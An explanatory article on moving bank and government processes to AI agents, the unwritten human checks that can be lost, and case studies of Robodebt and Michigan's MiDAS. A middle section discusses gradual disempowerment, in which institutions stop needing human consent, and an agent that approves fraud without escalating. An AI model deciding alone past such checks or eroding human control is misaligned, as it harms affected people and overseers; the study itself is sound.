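# Handing institutional processes from people to AI agents without losing safeguards

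## What does it mean to hand a process to AI agents, and what can be lost?

An institutional process is the series of steps an organization takes to turn a request into an action, as when a bank releases a payment, an insurer settles a claim, or a benefit office starts an allowance. For decades people have done this work with the help of software. In the mid-2020s, banks and other large organizations began to hand parts of it to AI agents, AI systems that carry out a task over several steps and act in other systems, for example by approving a payment.

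With a chatbot, a person types a request, reads the answer and decides what to do next. *A Practical Guide to Agentic AI Transition in Organizations* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a program that does these steps itself. It writes the request to a language model, interprets the answer and triggers the next action, using databases and other software as it goes. Handing a process to agents therefore replaces some of the people in it, as well as their tools. The old process is the people, software and habits that did the work before the change, and the habits are the hardest of these to see.

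### How much the agent decides

Suppose a clerk decides whether to release a payment. An advisory tool gives the clerk a summary, a score or a draft, and the clerk still reads the case and makes the decision. An agent that needs approval works through the case, proposes a decision and waits for a person to accept it or send it back. An agent that decides alone releases the payment itself, and people learn of it afterwards from a report or a complaint, if at all.

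These distinctions are less clear in practice. A reviewer who approves several hundred proposals a day has the same formal power as one who approves ten, but has far less time to consider each proposal.

*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of firms by the Bank of England and Britain's financial regulator, was an early attempt to count these arrangements. Three quarters of the firms already used AI. According to The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*, 55% of the uses involved some automated decision-making, and in about a quarter of those the system made a range of decisions itself but left critical or ambiguous ones to people. Only 2% of the uses were fully autonomous. However, the survey covered all kinds of AI, and only 17% of the uses involved foundation models, the large general-purpose models that today's agents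 run on.

### Safeguards, written and unwritten

A safeguard is anything in a process that prevents, catches or limits harm. Some safeguards are documented controls, written into a rule, procedure or program, such as a second signature on large payments or a form that rejects an impossible date of birth. Others are tacit checks, which people perform, usually because experience has taught them to, although no document requires or describes them.

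An invented pension office receives 10,000 requests a month to change the bank account into which it pays a pension. The manual requires an identity check. The clerk compares the name, date of birth and reference number with the file and inspects a copy of an identity document. If everything matches, the clerk changes the account.

When a request seems odd, one experienced clerk also telephones the pensioner on the number already in the file, a step that no document mentions. For example, a man of 84 who has always written by hand might send a typed email that names an account at an online bank and asks the office to confirm on a new mobile number. None of this breaks a rule. About once in 20,000 requests, or once every two months at this office's volume, the pensioner says he never asked for a change, and the clerk stops a fraud.

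The office then commissions an agent. The developers turn the manual into instructions, and the testers use the same manual to write test cases for a valid document, an expired one, a name that does not match and a missing reference number. The agent handles all of them correctly. The testers would learn nothing even if they included the fraud itself, because the thief has stolen genuine details and the identity check succeeds. Changing the account is correct according to the manual, so the testers would record the agent's change as a pass.

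Testing the agent against past decisions would be only slightly better. A random sample of 1,000 old requests has only about a 5% chance of containing a fraud that the call stopped. Over a full 20,000 requests, an agent that approved the one fraud but otherwise matched the clerks would agree with them 99.995% of the time. The file for that one disagreement would show a clerk refusing a request that met every condition, and a tester could easily record it as the clerk's mistake.

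A capable model might notice the odd email too, but that won't stop the request unless the agent can also place a call or escalate the case, which means passing it to a person instead of deciding it. The manual provides for neither. Worse, an agent that held up requests whose papers were in order would fail the written tests, and the developers would probably correct that behavior.

Bandara and colleagues describe the same weakness in real projects. They write that informal rules and judgment built up over years are rarely documented and that engineers seldom have direct access to them, so agents "behave correctly in ideal scenarios but break down in real-world conditions." They are arguing from their experience of building such systems and give no count of failures. The pension office shows why failures would be hard to count, because the loss appears in no test result and the first sign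 of it is a pensioner whose money has not arrived.

How much the office loses depends on the authority it gives the agent. If the agent only advises, the clerk still opens the request, sees the typed email and can make a phone call. If she only approves the agent's proposals, her judgment depends on what appears on her screen, and a line reading "identity confirmed, change recommended" gives her no reason for suspicion. If the agent decides alone, the clerk no longer makes the call.

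### Ways of changing over

The cutover is the moment when the new process takes over live work. Organizations can arrange it in several ways, and the choice affects how many people a missing safeguard harms before anyone notices.

| Term | What happens | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-event cutover, or "big bang" | All the work moves at once. | The change is quick, and the office never pays for two processes. | A fault that testing missed can reach every case from the first day. |
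| Phased cutover | The work moves in portions, and managers decide after each whether to continue or stop. | A fault harms only the portion that has moved. | The office has to run and staff two processes, sometimes for months. |
| Parallel run | The old and new processes handle the same cases, and staff compare the results. | Disagreements come to light on real cases. | The office does the work twice and must also investigate the differences. |
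| Shadow mode | This is a parallel run in which the office records the new system's results but does not act on them. | The new system's mistakes cannot hurt anyone during the trial. | Nobody learns how customers, or fraudsters, would respond to its decisions. |
| Rollback | Live work returns to the old process after cutover. | It limits how long a fault can do damage. | The office must keep the old software and skills ready, which eats into the savings. |

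Going back to the old process is harder than it looks when that process depended largely on people. The pension office could switch its former software back on in an afternoon, but the clerk who knew when to telephone may have retired. Some companies that replaced staff with AI have since reversed that decision, but rehiring for a post does not bring back what its last holder knew.

### How far handovers had gone by late 2026

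BNY, the New York bank that clears most US Treasury bills, is among the best-described cases, though much of the description comes from Microsoft, one of its suppliers. Microsoft's May 2026 case study, *The making of a Frontier Firm*, reports that the bank has nearly 140 "digital employees", each with login credentials, an employee number and a human supervisor. One repairs payments. It reads the address on a cross-border transaction, queries a mapping service to determine whether "York" is in the United Kingdom, South Africa or Western Australia, checks the country code and submits the corrected payment to a person for review. Another drafts replies to clients who ask why a transfer has not settled, and a manager reviews the drafts.

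These agents need approval, but at least one at BNY goes further. Microsoft's *Meet the inaugural class of the Frontier Firm AI Initiative*, from December 2025, describes a "digital engineer" that scans the bank's code and makes simple improvements itself. Microsoft put the total number of agents at 150 then, so in five months either the number fell slightly or the way of counting changed.

Microsoft reports that payment validations that took five or six minutes now take under 30 seconds, and that open payment investigations fell by nearly 80%. These figures measure speed and backlog, so they don't show whether more or fewer wrong payments now get through. In the same case study, reviewers kept sending back some of the payment agent's responses. Microsoft says the responses were not wrong and attributes the rejections to the reviewers' "ingrained habits" from the old way of working. The team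 responded with "coaching, recalibration, retraining." That may well have been right, but a tacit check looks the same as an ingrained habit, and Microsoft does not report whether anyone asked what those habits had been catching.

DBS, Singapore's largest bank, gives its agents a more advisory role. In August 2026 it began giving about 1,500 relationship managers and credit risk managers agents that draft credit memos, which assess corporate borrowers, according to finews.asia's *DBS Rolls Out Agentic AI to 1'500 Bankers*. The bank first ran a pilot with 150 employees. The agents perform more than 70 tasks, and the managers then refine the draft using their knowledge of the client. A month earlier, DBS (2026) had announced that its assistant for corporate customers was "fully agentic" in Singapore, where it has 350,000 corporate users. The bank's examples are mostly look-ups, such as checking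 whether a payment to a supplier went through, and the assistant acts only on instructions from logged-in customers.

The data on government are more limited. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), published in April, includes a survey of 130 central banks and financial regulators about their own use of AI. A third were running pilots and 18% were scaling AI up, while 48% were still exploring it or had not engaged with it. The most common supervisory uses were market surveillance and misconduct detection, for which 31% of authorities were piloting or deploying AI. These figures cover AI of every kind, not only agents. A regulator that scans trades for misconduct is also doing a rather different job from a benefit office that decides claims.

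Surveys disagree about how far financial firms have adopted AI agents. In the Cambridge survey, 52% of 352 financial firms were adopting agentic AI, but 29% were still running pilots and only 23% had gone further. Financial technology companies, which adopt faster than traditional institutions, made up more than half of the sample. CIO Dive cites a June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, in which 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those firms gave them autonomy. That would mean about 58% of financial firms have autonomous agents. Unless the two samples differ greatly, the results are consistent only if "deployed" includes pilots or "autonomy" can mean very little.

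Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, a feature for the trade publication Risk.net, advise readers to take claims of adoption "with a pinch of salt" because the industry has no clear definition and no way to gauge returns. In the Cambridge survey, 55% of all firms and 76% of large institutions found the value of AI hard to measure. Suppliers' numbers are also hard to interpret. In November 2026, PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic’s Claude to Work* (2026) relayed that Barclays runs 120,000 client emails a day through Anthropic's model Claude, but that figure doesn't show whether the model sorts the emails, drafts replies or sends them.

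The doubts predate these figures. Mousavizadeh and Ayles (2025), in *Why agentic is so hard*, a newsletter from the research firm Evident, judged in June 2025 that banks were "overpromising and underdelivering" on agents and that BNY, among others, kept people in the loop at every step. In November, their *Agentic AI's generation gap* (2025) cited a study in which junior bank employees were twice as likely as others to call agentic AI "not very valuable" to their organization. It also quoted a calculation from Jason Droege, who runs the data company Scale AI, that a chain of ten agents working in sequence, each right 85% of the time, is right only about 20% of the time. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nobody catches them on the way, and the models have improved considerably since.

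So the claims of autonomy deserve some skepticism. The change in staff's daily work is easier to believe, and the November newsletter gives a clear example. Relationship managers at the Bank of Singapore used to take ten days to go through roughly 40 documents and write a memo on where a new client's wealth came from. About ten agents now produce the memo in an hour. An executive at the parent bank says the managers' job is to "submit the documents, proofread it, and then submit it to their boss." A person still checks the agents' work before a decision is made, but a proofreader has fewer chances to notice something that no form covers than someone who spends days reading the documents.

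Banks seem to take this risk seriously. In the Cambridge survey, 60% of traditional financial institutions and 42% of regulators named the loss of human oversight and "collective forgetting" among their concerns about AI. Collective forgetting means roughly that staff gradually lose the knowledge they need to step in by hand.

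## Why do organizations depend on checks that nobody wrote down?

The clerk in the invented pension office could easily describe the phone call she makes when a request looks odd. She would find it much harder to explain what makes one look odd, because she reacts to signs she has never listed.

The philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) wrote in *Tacit Knowing* that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist can keep his balance with no idea, or the wrong idea, of how he does it. Polanyi argued that a skilled person attends to the whole and relies on the details without attending to them. Recognizing a face works the same way. The British police of his day assembled likenesses of suspects from a file of 550 facial features, but the result was still only one clue among others, although anyone who knew the man could recognize him at a glance. Medical students who have learned symptoms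 from textbooks still learn to diagnose from a teacher at the bedside.

Polanyi thought such knowledge could be studied, but never completely. Researchers can film a skilled worker and identify some of the movements, and he accepted that this helps in training. But he thought a person who has learned the fragments of a skill must still discover how to combine them. An organization that interviews the clerk should therefore expect to recover only part of what she knows. The suspicion that prompts her call may be harder to write down than the call itself.

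### Why procedures leave gaps

Even a clerk who understood her own habits perfectly could not write a complete manual, because some of the cases it must cover have not happened yet. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument about chemical plants and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote that procedures "cannot cover all the possibilities", so companies expect operators to fill the gaps. She found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence.

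Operators never write down some of what they know because it concerns the current state of the plant. Bainbridge noted that people who control a process by hand may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it is doing. Longer-term knowledge develops only through use, and she reported a concern that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. *Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?* (Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues, 2026) calls the same loss "uninvention" in companies that automate processes they do not fully understand. It is a position paper with two examples from manufacturing, which support the idea but do not show how often this happens.

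The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel distinguishes "work as imagined" by the people who design and manage it from "work as done". He argues that the two differ even when everyone is competent and honest. Time, staffing and information rarely match what the procedure assumes, so people adjust how they work. These adjustments explain why work usually goes right and why it sometimes goes wrong. Managers who investigate only failures don't see an adjustment until it has done damage, and then they tend to forbid it.

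In public offices, these adjustments also determine what citizens receive. In *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy*, the political scientist Michael Lipsky (1969) described officials who deal with the public directly, have considerable independence and discretion, and can greatly affect people's lives. He later argued in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* that these officials' decisions and routines effectively become the policy. For example, a legislature may promise help to families in hardship, but a caseworker decides many times a week whether a particular family qualifies.

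Employees sometimes show how much an organization depends on their adjustments by withdrawing them. In a work-to-rule strike, they do exactly what the regulations require and nothing more, which disrupts the work because the regulations don't fully describe it. James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) describes Paris taxi drivers who brought traffic to a halt by all obeying the traffic code at once. Workers in a dispute with Caterpillar, the heavy machinery maker, went back to the engineers' official procedures, knowing that these would slow production and lower quality.

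The strikes show that organizations need unwritten practice to keep running, but they are weaker evidence that it keeps organizations safe. Much of that practice is shortcuts, which can remove a safeguard as easily as supply one.

### What the unwritten checks look like

In February 2016, thieves sent false instructions to move nearly $1 billion out of the account that Bangladesh's central bank held in New York. Transfers worth $81 million reached the Philippines. Another transfer, for $20 million, named a Sri Lankan "fandation" as its recipient. Reuters reported that the misspelling led Deutsche Bank, which was routing the payment, to ask for clarification, and the central bank then stopped it. People notice an anomaly like this because it doesn't match what they have learned to expect from thousands of ordinary cases that nobody thought worth recording. A bank could add a rule about spelling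 afterwards, but the rule would miss a false instruction with no spelling mistakes.

Sometimes nothing in a file looks wrong, but it lacks the fact the decision depends on. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (Li and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a policy that staff should empathize with an upset customer before discussing a solution. One customer wanted to know the amount of her refund, and repeated sympathy made her angrier. An experienced employee would ask whether she needed sympathy or information. Manuals tend to handle such situations with an instruction like "complex cases go to a human", which leaves "complex" undefined. The missing fact differs from case to case, so asking for it rarely becomes a standard step.

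Staff also repair bad input when they recognize the cause of the error. Suppose a clerk at the pension office reads the date of birth on a form as 3 April 1941, but the file has 4 March. The manual tells her to reject a mismatch. She sees that the pensioner's daughter posted the form from Chicago, realizes that the daughter wrote the month first, and corrects the date. The database then contains only the right date, so a developer who studies the records will conclude that forms arrive without errors. Li and Zhao cite earlier research in which such workarounds got the job done but kept the organization from learning about a recurring fault.

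When the manual doesn't cover a problem, people ask a colleague. The anthropologist Julian Orr studied photocopier technicians, who diagnosed stubborn faults partly by telling one another "war stories", as Li and Zhao call them in summarizing his work. The stories preserved cases that the official documentation had missed. Nobody records these conversations, and a manager can mistake them for idle time. Their value also depends on knowing whom to ask, which changes whenever somebody leaves.

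Delay can also be a check, though it is the hardest one to defend in a performance review. In September 1960 a drug company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already sold in Europe, in the United States. Frances Kelsey, the reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, thought the evidence of its safety was weak. The application would take effect after 60 days unless the agency objected, so she repeatedly declared it incomplete and asked for more data, despite pressure from the company. In November 1961 doctors in Germany linked the drug to severe birth defects. The law allowed Kelsey to ask for data, but no rule required her to keep asking. People delay when they are uneasy but do not yet have grounds to refuse. Often a delay is just slowness, and the statistics do not distinguish that from a delay like Kelsey's.

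Refusing an improper order is rarer. In September 1972 the White House counsel, John Dean, gave the head of the US tax agency, Johnnie Walters, a list of President Nixon's political opponents to investigate. Walters consulted the Treasury secretary, locked the list in a safe and did nothing. Such orders come through the proper channel but have an improper purpose. Organizations seldom write down when their staff should disobey, and refusal works best when a superior expects it and so never gives the order, which leaves no record.

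Software can make refusal impossible. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Whistleblowing and the machine*, contrast "regimented" systems, in which nobody can break a rule, with "normative" ones, in which people can break it and answer for it later. A payment program that gives the clerk no way to hold an authorized transfer is regimented. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that human control was necessary to avoid nuclear war and asks whether military AI can allow this kind of disobedience.

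The remaining check is reporting wrongdoing, which people turn to when the organization itself is at fault and the boss they would complain to may be the culprit. In 2013 Howard Wilkinson, who ran Baltic trading at Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank, warned executives that its Estonian branch was dealing with a British-registered company that had filed false accounts. An investigation for the bank later found that about €200 billion had flowed through the branch's accounts for foreign customers, much of it suspicious.

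Lawmakers have done more to write down rules for reporting than for any other check. Slavkovik and colleagues explain that a 2019 European Union directive requires channels for reports, proper investigation and protection from retaliation. But they adopt a definition in which whistleblowing is "non-obligatory", so individuals still decide whether to report, and fear stops many from doing so. Li and Zhao warn that a permanent record of who reported which failure can make staff less candid, so trying to document what staff know may leave more of it hidden.

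An AI agent could in principle also refuse and report, and researchers have begun to test whether agents do. Slavkovik and colleagues sketch a system in which a machine reports its own producer through authorized channels, while an institution screens out false reports and protects the source. They concede that for now this would be closer to auditing than whistleblowing, because current machines are not aware that what they are doing might be illegal.

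### Do institutions behave better because they need people?

Walters could refuse partly because the White House needed the tax agency's cooperation. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper by the AI researchers Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), applies this point to institutions generally. It argues that they serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions cannot function without human labor and consent. A state needs officials, who have some discretion in how they apply its laws, and security forces, who can refuse to act against the population. As AI takes over this work, the paper argues, the state can function without the consent of either group. Similar changes in the economy and in culture reinforce the loss, until people have little influence over the systems they depend on and cannot regain it, even if no AI system seizes power.

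*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) states part of the argument as a theorem. Let *D* be how much the AI depends on people, *C* the cost that conflict would impose on it, and *s* the share of resources that people need. Institutions that work by making conflict costly protect people only while *D* + *C* > *s*. Laws that still bound the AI after people had lost their leverage would also protect them, but that protection would depend on the values of whoever or whatever enforced the laws.

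*Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, replies that humans were never in control. It argues that an individual has almost no bargaining power against a united society, but societies rarely unite against one person. AI systems in China and America are also unlikely to collude, it adds, so checks and balances should persist. Rival institutions do restrain one another, and a bank that mistreats its customers still faces courts and competitors. But the argument made by Kulveit and colleagues does not require AI systems to collude, only that each institution separately finds it can manage without its staff.

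The most detailed reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, describes itself as rough notes and disputes where the process ends. It argues that if AI systems do what their owners want, those owners keep their power, and the danger is that a few people will have too much of it. People would still own capital and could tax whatever AI earned. It also suggests that handing decisions to well-aligned AI might even be good, given how selfish and incompetent humans can be, and that a gradual problem leaves time to respond.

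Staff who refuse improper orders help guard against the concentration of power. Whether an AI agent in their place would do the same depends heavily on whose instructions it puts first. An agent aligned with the White House of 1972 would have started the tax investigations the White House wanted, while an agent aligned with the tax code might have refused more reliably than most officials.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out opposition, although people have often organized against technologies and changed their course. This is a fair criticism of the forecast. But people need something to oppose, and the loss of a small unwritten check, such as a clerk's telephone call, is unlikely to make them organize.

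The forecast about humanity is still speculative. It is much easier to accept the narrower claim that an employer who needs its staff's cooperation has to consider that they might refuse. A single office can lose the protection this gives long before a civilization does.

### The case against keeping unwritten practice

A clerk who has the discretion to protect one pensioner can also use it to favor another. Lipsky observed that agencies favor some clients, such as those most likely to make the agency's results look good, even where the rules call for equal treatment. He looked for the cause in the conditions of the work rather than in the workers' backgrounds, which he did not think would explain the bias. If he was right, hiring fairer clerks would not be enough, and an AI agent that never falls behind with its cases might treat people more equally.

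Polanyi's point also reveals a drawback of relying on the clerk's judgment. If she cannot list what makes a request look odd, nobody can confirm that a foreign surname doesn't make her suspicious. The people she telephones wait longer for their money, and they cannot appeal against a suspicion that she never recorded. The protection also depends on which clerk handles the request, since another clerk may not call the pensioner at all.

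Refusal has the same weakness. In 2015 Kim Davis, a county clerk in Kentucky, refused to issue marriage licenses after the Supreme Court ruled that same-sex couples had a right to marry. She said she was following her conscience, and Walters might have said the same. Refusal works as a safeguard only when the order is improper, and the person refusing is not always the best judge of that.

Other habits are hard to interpret. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where the operators would switch the process to manual during the night shift unless managers were present. She took this as a sign of how much skill matters to people. Running the process manually may have kept the operators in practice for an emergency, or it may have wasted a good control system.

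Turning every such habit into a written rule would be a poor solution. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, describes how US agencies accumulated procedures, each meant to make their decisions easier to review, until the procedures together became hard for anyone to follow. Recently, changing one number in the air-quality standard for fine particles took three years and produced a 200-page preamble. Caputo hopes that AI will let courts and citizens question such records easily. If so, an agent whose reasons anyone can inspect would have an advantage over a clerk acting on a hunch, provided that the recorded reasons are the ones that produced the decision.

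### Chesterton's fence

In 1929, the English writer G. K. Chesterton suggested that a reformer who sees no use for a fence across a road should find out why it is there before asking permission to remove it. People who don't know why something exists are badly placed to judge that it is useless.

Chesterton's rule helps prevent hasty removals. It still allows people to remove the fence if the reason for it turns out to be bad or out of date. But it assumes that somebody can find the reason, and with unwritten checks, often nobody can. The clerk who started the calls may have died, and her colleagues may know only that "we sometimes ring people". Taken literally, the rule would then require the office to keep making the calls forever.

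Stopping the calls for a month would be a poor way to test whether they are needed. They stop a fraud only about once every two months, so there is about a 61% chance that the month would contain none, and a manager would then probably conclude, wrongly, that the calls were useless. The office would need about six months to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fraud, and on average three pensioners would lose money during that trial. The office would do better to continue the calls for those six months and record what they catch, even though nobody remembers why they began.

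Some dangers are too rare to count in this way. The office then has to weigh the burden of the practice against the worst harm it might plausibly be preventing, and ask whether it could discover and undo that harm in time. A two-minute call is worth keeping even if the office only suspects that it prevents harm. A second signature that delays every payment for a week needs stronger evidence, and the office could reasonably drop it for small payments first, where a mistake loses little money and the office can restore the signature quickly.

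The presumption in favor of keeping an unexplained practice should be reversed when the practice burdens particular people. If clerks have always asked immigrants for an extra document and nobody can explain why, the office should stop asking unless someone finds a good reason. Chesterton's fence stood across an empty road, so the reformer could easily take time to think about why it was there, but an applicant who needs money for rent can't wait while the office looks for a reason.

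## What happened when governments automated work that staff had been checking?

The pension office is invented, but three governments took staff out of similar processes in the 2010s. Australia automated the recovery of welfare overpayments, the US state of Michigan automated findings of unemployment fraud, and Canada automated much of the work of paying its civil servants. Official inquiries later worked out what those staff had been doing.

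Unlike modern AI agents, all three systems applied fixed rules that programmers had written in advance. The Australian inquiry found that its country's system had "no ability to move outside of specific and defined action", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. The cases are evidence of what can happen when an institution removes a human step from a process, whatever replaces it, but they don't show how well a language model would judge an unusual request.

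### Robodebt: averaging in place of an investigation

Australia's welfare service, Centrelink, calculates benefits for each fortnight. Claimants with jobs report what they earned that fortnight, and the benefit shrinks as earnings rise. Employers report the same wages to the tax office, but as a total for a longer period, often the whole year. The Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, compared the two records and found roughly 300,000 discrepancies a year.

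In *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system*, acting Commonwealth Ombudsman Richard Glenn (2017) described what the staff did next. The department ranked the discrepancies by risk and gave the riskiest 20,000 or so to compliance officers. An officer contacted the claimant if necessary and, if an overpayment seemed likely, sent a legal notice asking for payslips. If this did not settle the question, the officer used the department's legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. The officer then typed the earnings for each fortnight into a debt calculator. Guidelines allowed officers to divide the annual total evenly across the period, a method known as income averaging, only after trying "every possible means" of finding the real figures.

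The scheme the press called Robodebt removed the officer from most cases. It began with a pilot in 2015 and went online in 2016. Software sent claimants the tax office's figure to confirm or correct on a website. If they did not answer, or left gaps, the software filled in the missing information by averaging. The department stopped asking employers for payroll records, so claimants had to find the evidence themselves. The department expected to carry out about 783,000 reviews in 2016–17.

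Suppose a claimant earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year, then loses her job. For the other 13, she correctly reports that she earns nothing and receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight. To keep the arithmetic simple, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100 a fortnight. Her employer tells the tax office that it paid her $26,000 that year but doesn't say when she left. The software divides $26,000 by 26 and records her as earning $1,000 in every fortnight.

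| Each fortnight | While employed | While unemployed |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged earnings | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | No claim | $50 |
| Supposed overpayment | $0 | $450 |

The reduction is half of $900, or $450, in each fortnight of unemployment. Although she owes nothing, this comes to a debt of $5,850 over 13 fortnights, and the 10% penalty that the scheme added automatically in many cases raises it to $6,435.

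Every figure in the example is correct, which makes the error hard for the claimant to see. If the website asks her to confirm that she earned $26,000, she will probably say yes. Glenn reported that a casual security guard, Mr S, confirmed such a figure and received a debt of A$3,777.43, which the department later reduced to zero. In a case even closer to the example, Ms H told Glenn's office that she had left her job in November 2010 and had informed Centrelink when she claimed benefits, but her employer's record covered the whole year. The software produced a debt of A$5,874.53. She asked for a reassessment, and a compliance officer wrongly decided that she had worked all year. A debt collector was demanding payment before the department reduced this debt to zero too.

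Averaging can also favor the claimant. Someone who earned $200 in one fortnight and nothing in the next would lose $50 of benefit under the invented rule, but averaging treats both fortnights as $100, so there would be no deduction. The method is reliable only for people with steady earnings, who are less likely to need benefits for part of the year. Peter Whiteford, who studied averaging for the later inquiry, explained in The Conversation that students are especially at risk of errors because the academic year does not match the tax year. A student who finishes a course in November and starts a job in January has study payments and wages in the same tax year.

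*Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*, a paper by Meers, Durvasula and colleagues on the Ombudsman's staff, explains why the fault was easy to miss. The method of calculating a debt had not changed, but "the information being fed into the calculation tool was qualitatively different." A tester who gave the old and new calculators the same fortnightly earnings would have got the same answer from both, but the test would not have covered the officers' letters to employers, which had produced those earnings figures.

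### Why the warnings about Robodebt failed

The department ran a pilot on about 2,600 people. Only 40% of them made contact after the first letter, and few appealed, which may have looked like acceptance. But staff still handled the cases by hand, both in the pilot and in the next stage, which covered 100,000 discrepancies. Glenn thought the project's managers had missed the significance of this. Everyone who responded at that stage had spoken to an officer "capable of listening to explanations, making judgements" and guiding them through the process. The department had tested averaging with officers on the telephone, and then launched it largely without them.

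The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, reported that the department deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online (much of the commission's overview appears in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023). The department asked about earnings from as long as five years earlier, although it had told people on its website to keep payslips for only six months. Some letters went to old addresses. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

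By then the press had published many stories about false debts, including a report of a young man's suicide. The country's main welfare council had written to the minister in December 2016 to explain what was wrong with averaging. Complaints led the Ombudsman to investigate. In April 2017 he concluded that the debts were accurate, given the information the department had when it made each decision. He criticized the letters, the website and the planning, and recommended that the department study the risk of recovering more than people owed.

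Glenn gave as one reason for reassurance that about 20% of the people contacted were found to have no debt, much as under the old process. This was weak evidence, because only people who answered and explained the discrepancy could be in that 20%, while anyone who never saw the letter was counted as a debtor. The old process had also examined only the riskiest cases, so the full rollout may have included more discrepancies that were not really debts, as Glenn noted. The unchanged 20% was therefore a reason to investigate further.

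According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an internal department document from December 2014 recorded that averaging increased debts by 13.06%. In February 2017 the department told Glenn's office that it had not modeled how many debts would be too high or too low. Both statements could be true, because the 13.06% is a change in the total, not a count of wrong debts, but the department should at least have done that count once it had the figure.

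The scheme also had a legal problem that improving the website could not fix. Australia's Social Security Act bases benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight. In late 2014, lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015, ministers received written advice that the scheme would need new legislation. The version of the proposal that went to Cabinet weeks later did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was needed. The government expected the package containing the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

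When the Ombudsman asked for the 2014 advice, officials supplied it but said the scheme had changed since then. The Royal Commission found that this was untrue and called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal". In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by intentionally misleading the policy department while it was preparing the Cabinet proposal, and the other by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. It found that four other people referred by the Royal Commission had not acted corruptly. It recommended no prosecutions because too little of its evidence was admissible in court.

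The outside checks also failed. *Robodebt Royal Commission*, a summary by Australia's banking regulator, APRA, quotes Holmes as dismayed that none of the Ombudsman, the privacy regulator and the appeals tribunal had presented "any hindrance to the Scheme’s continuance."

In early 2017 the department put a telephone number on the letters, simplified the website and sent more of the complex cases to staff, but it kept averaging. It did not stop relying solely on averaging until November 2019, after the Solicitor-General, the government's chief legal adviser, had advised that parts of the process did not comply with the law. In 2020 the government reduced the averaged debts to zero. By then it had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023).

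### MiDAS: what the two error rates count

Michigan compared similar records to find people who had claimed unemployment benefits while working. Employers reported wages by quarter, but people qualified for benefits week by week. Before October 2013, staff at the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency looked into mismatches and asked the claimant or employer for more information if needed. They then decided whether the state had overpaid and whether the claimant had lied. The second decision mattered most because fraud carried heavy penalties.

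The agency then introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, which in many cases determined that a claimant had committed fraud and imposed the penalty without anyone reviewing the decision. Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* describes a state under financial strain. The agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and the state's auditor had found that it might be missing millions of dollars in overpayments.

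Averaging caused much of the harm here too. A worker who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter and then lost the job would appear to have earned $500 in every week. The benefits the worker legitimately collected in the other eight weeks would then look like fraud.

The first widely reported error rate comes from a 2016 review of more than 20,000 findings that the computer had made alone. The reviewers concluded that 93% were wrong, Michigan Public's *State review* reported. Carr gives 93% as the error rate of the whole system, but the review covered fewer than half of the roughly 50,000 fraud findings from the period.

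The other figure comes from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). It covers about 28,000 cases that the computer had flagged but in which staff had some involvement. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of these cases and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%. Both percentages include only people MiDAS flagged, so they don't measure how often it wrongly accused claimants in general.

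The reversal rate was therefore still very high when staff had some involvement. It was about half the rate for fully automatic findings, which might mean that staff had stopped some false accusations. But cases were not assigned to staff at random, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

A reversal also did not prove that the claimant was innocent. In 72% of the reversals announced in May 2017, the agency had averaged wages over a quarter, a practice that the US Department of Labor later disallowed for this purpose. Reviewers reversed these findings unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which the agency said employers often failed to do. Some of those claimants may have worked while drawing benefits, but the state had no adequate evidence that they had. In another 15% of reversals, reviewers reached the claimant and learned something new, and in 7.5% they used information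 that had arrived after the original decision.

Carr describes consequences well beyond the money that the state demanded, including seized tax refunds, lost homes and bankruptcies. The fund that received penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million by the time of the first review, according to Michigan Public. Carr writes that MiDAS wrongly accused about 40,000 people, but the agency gave that figure as the number of people whose cases were under review, and it upheld many of the findings.

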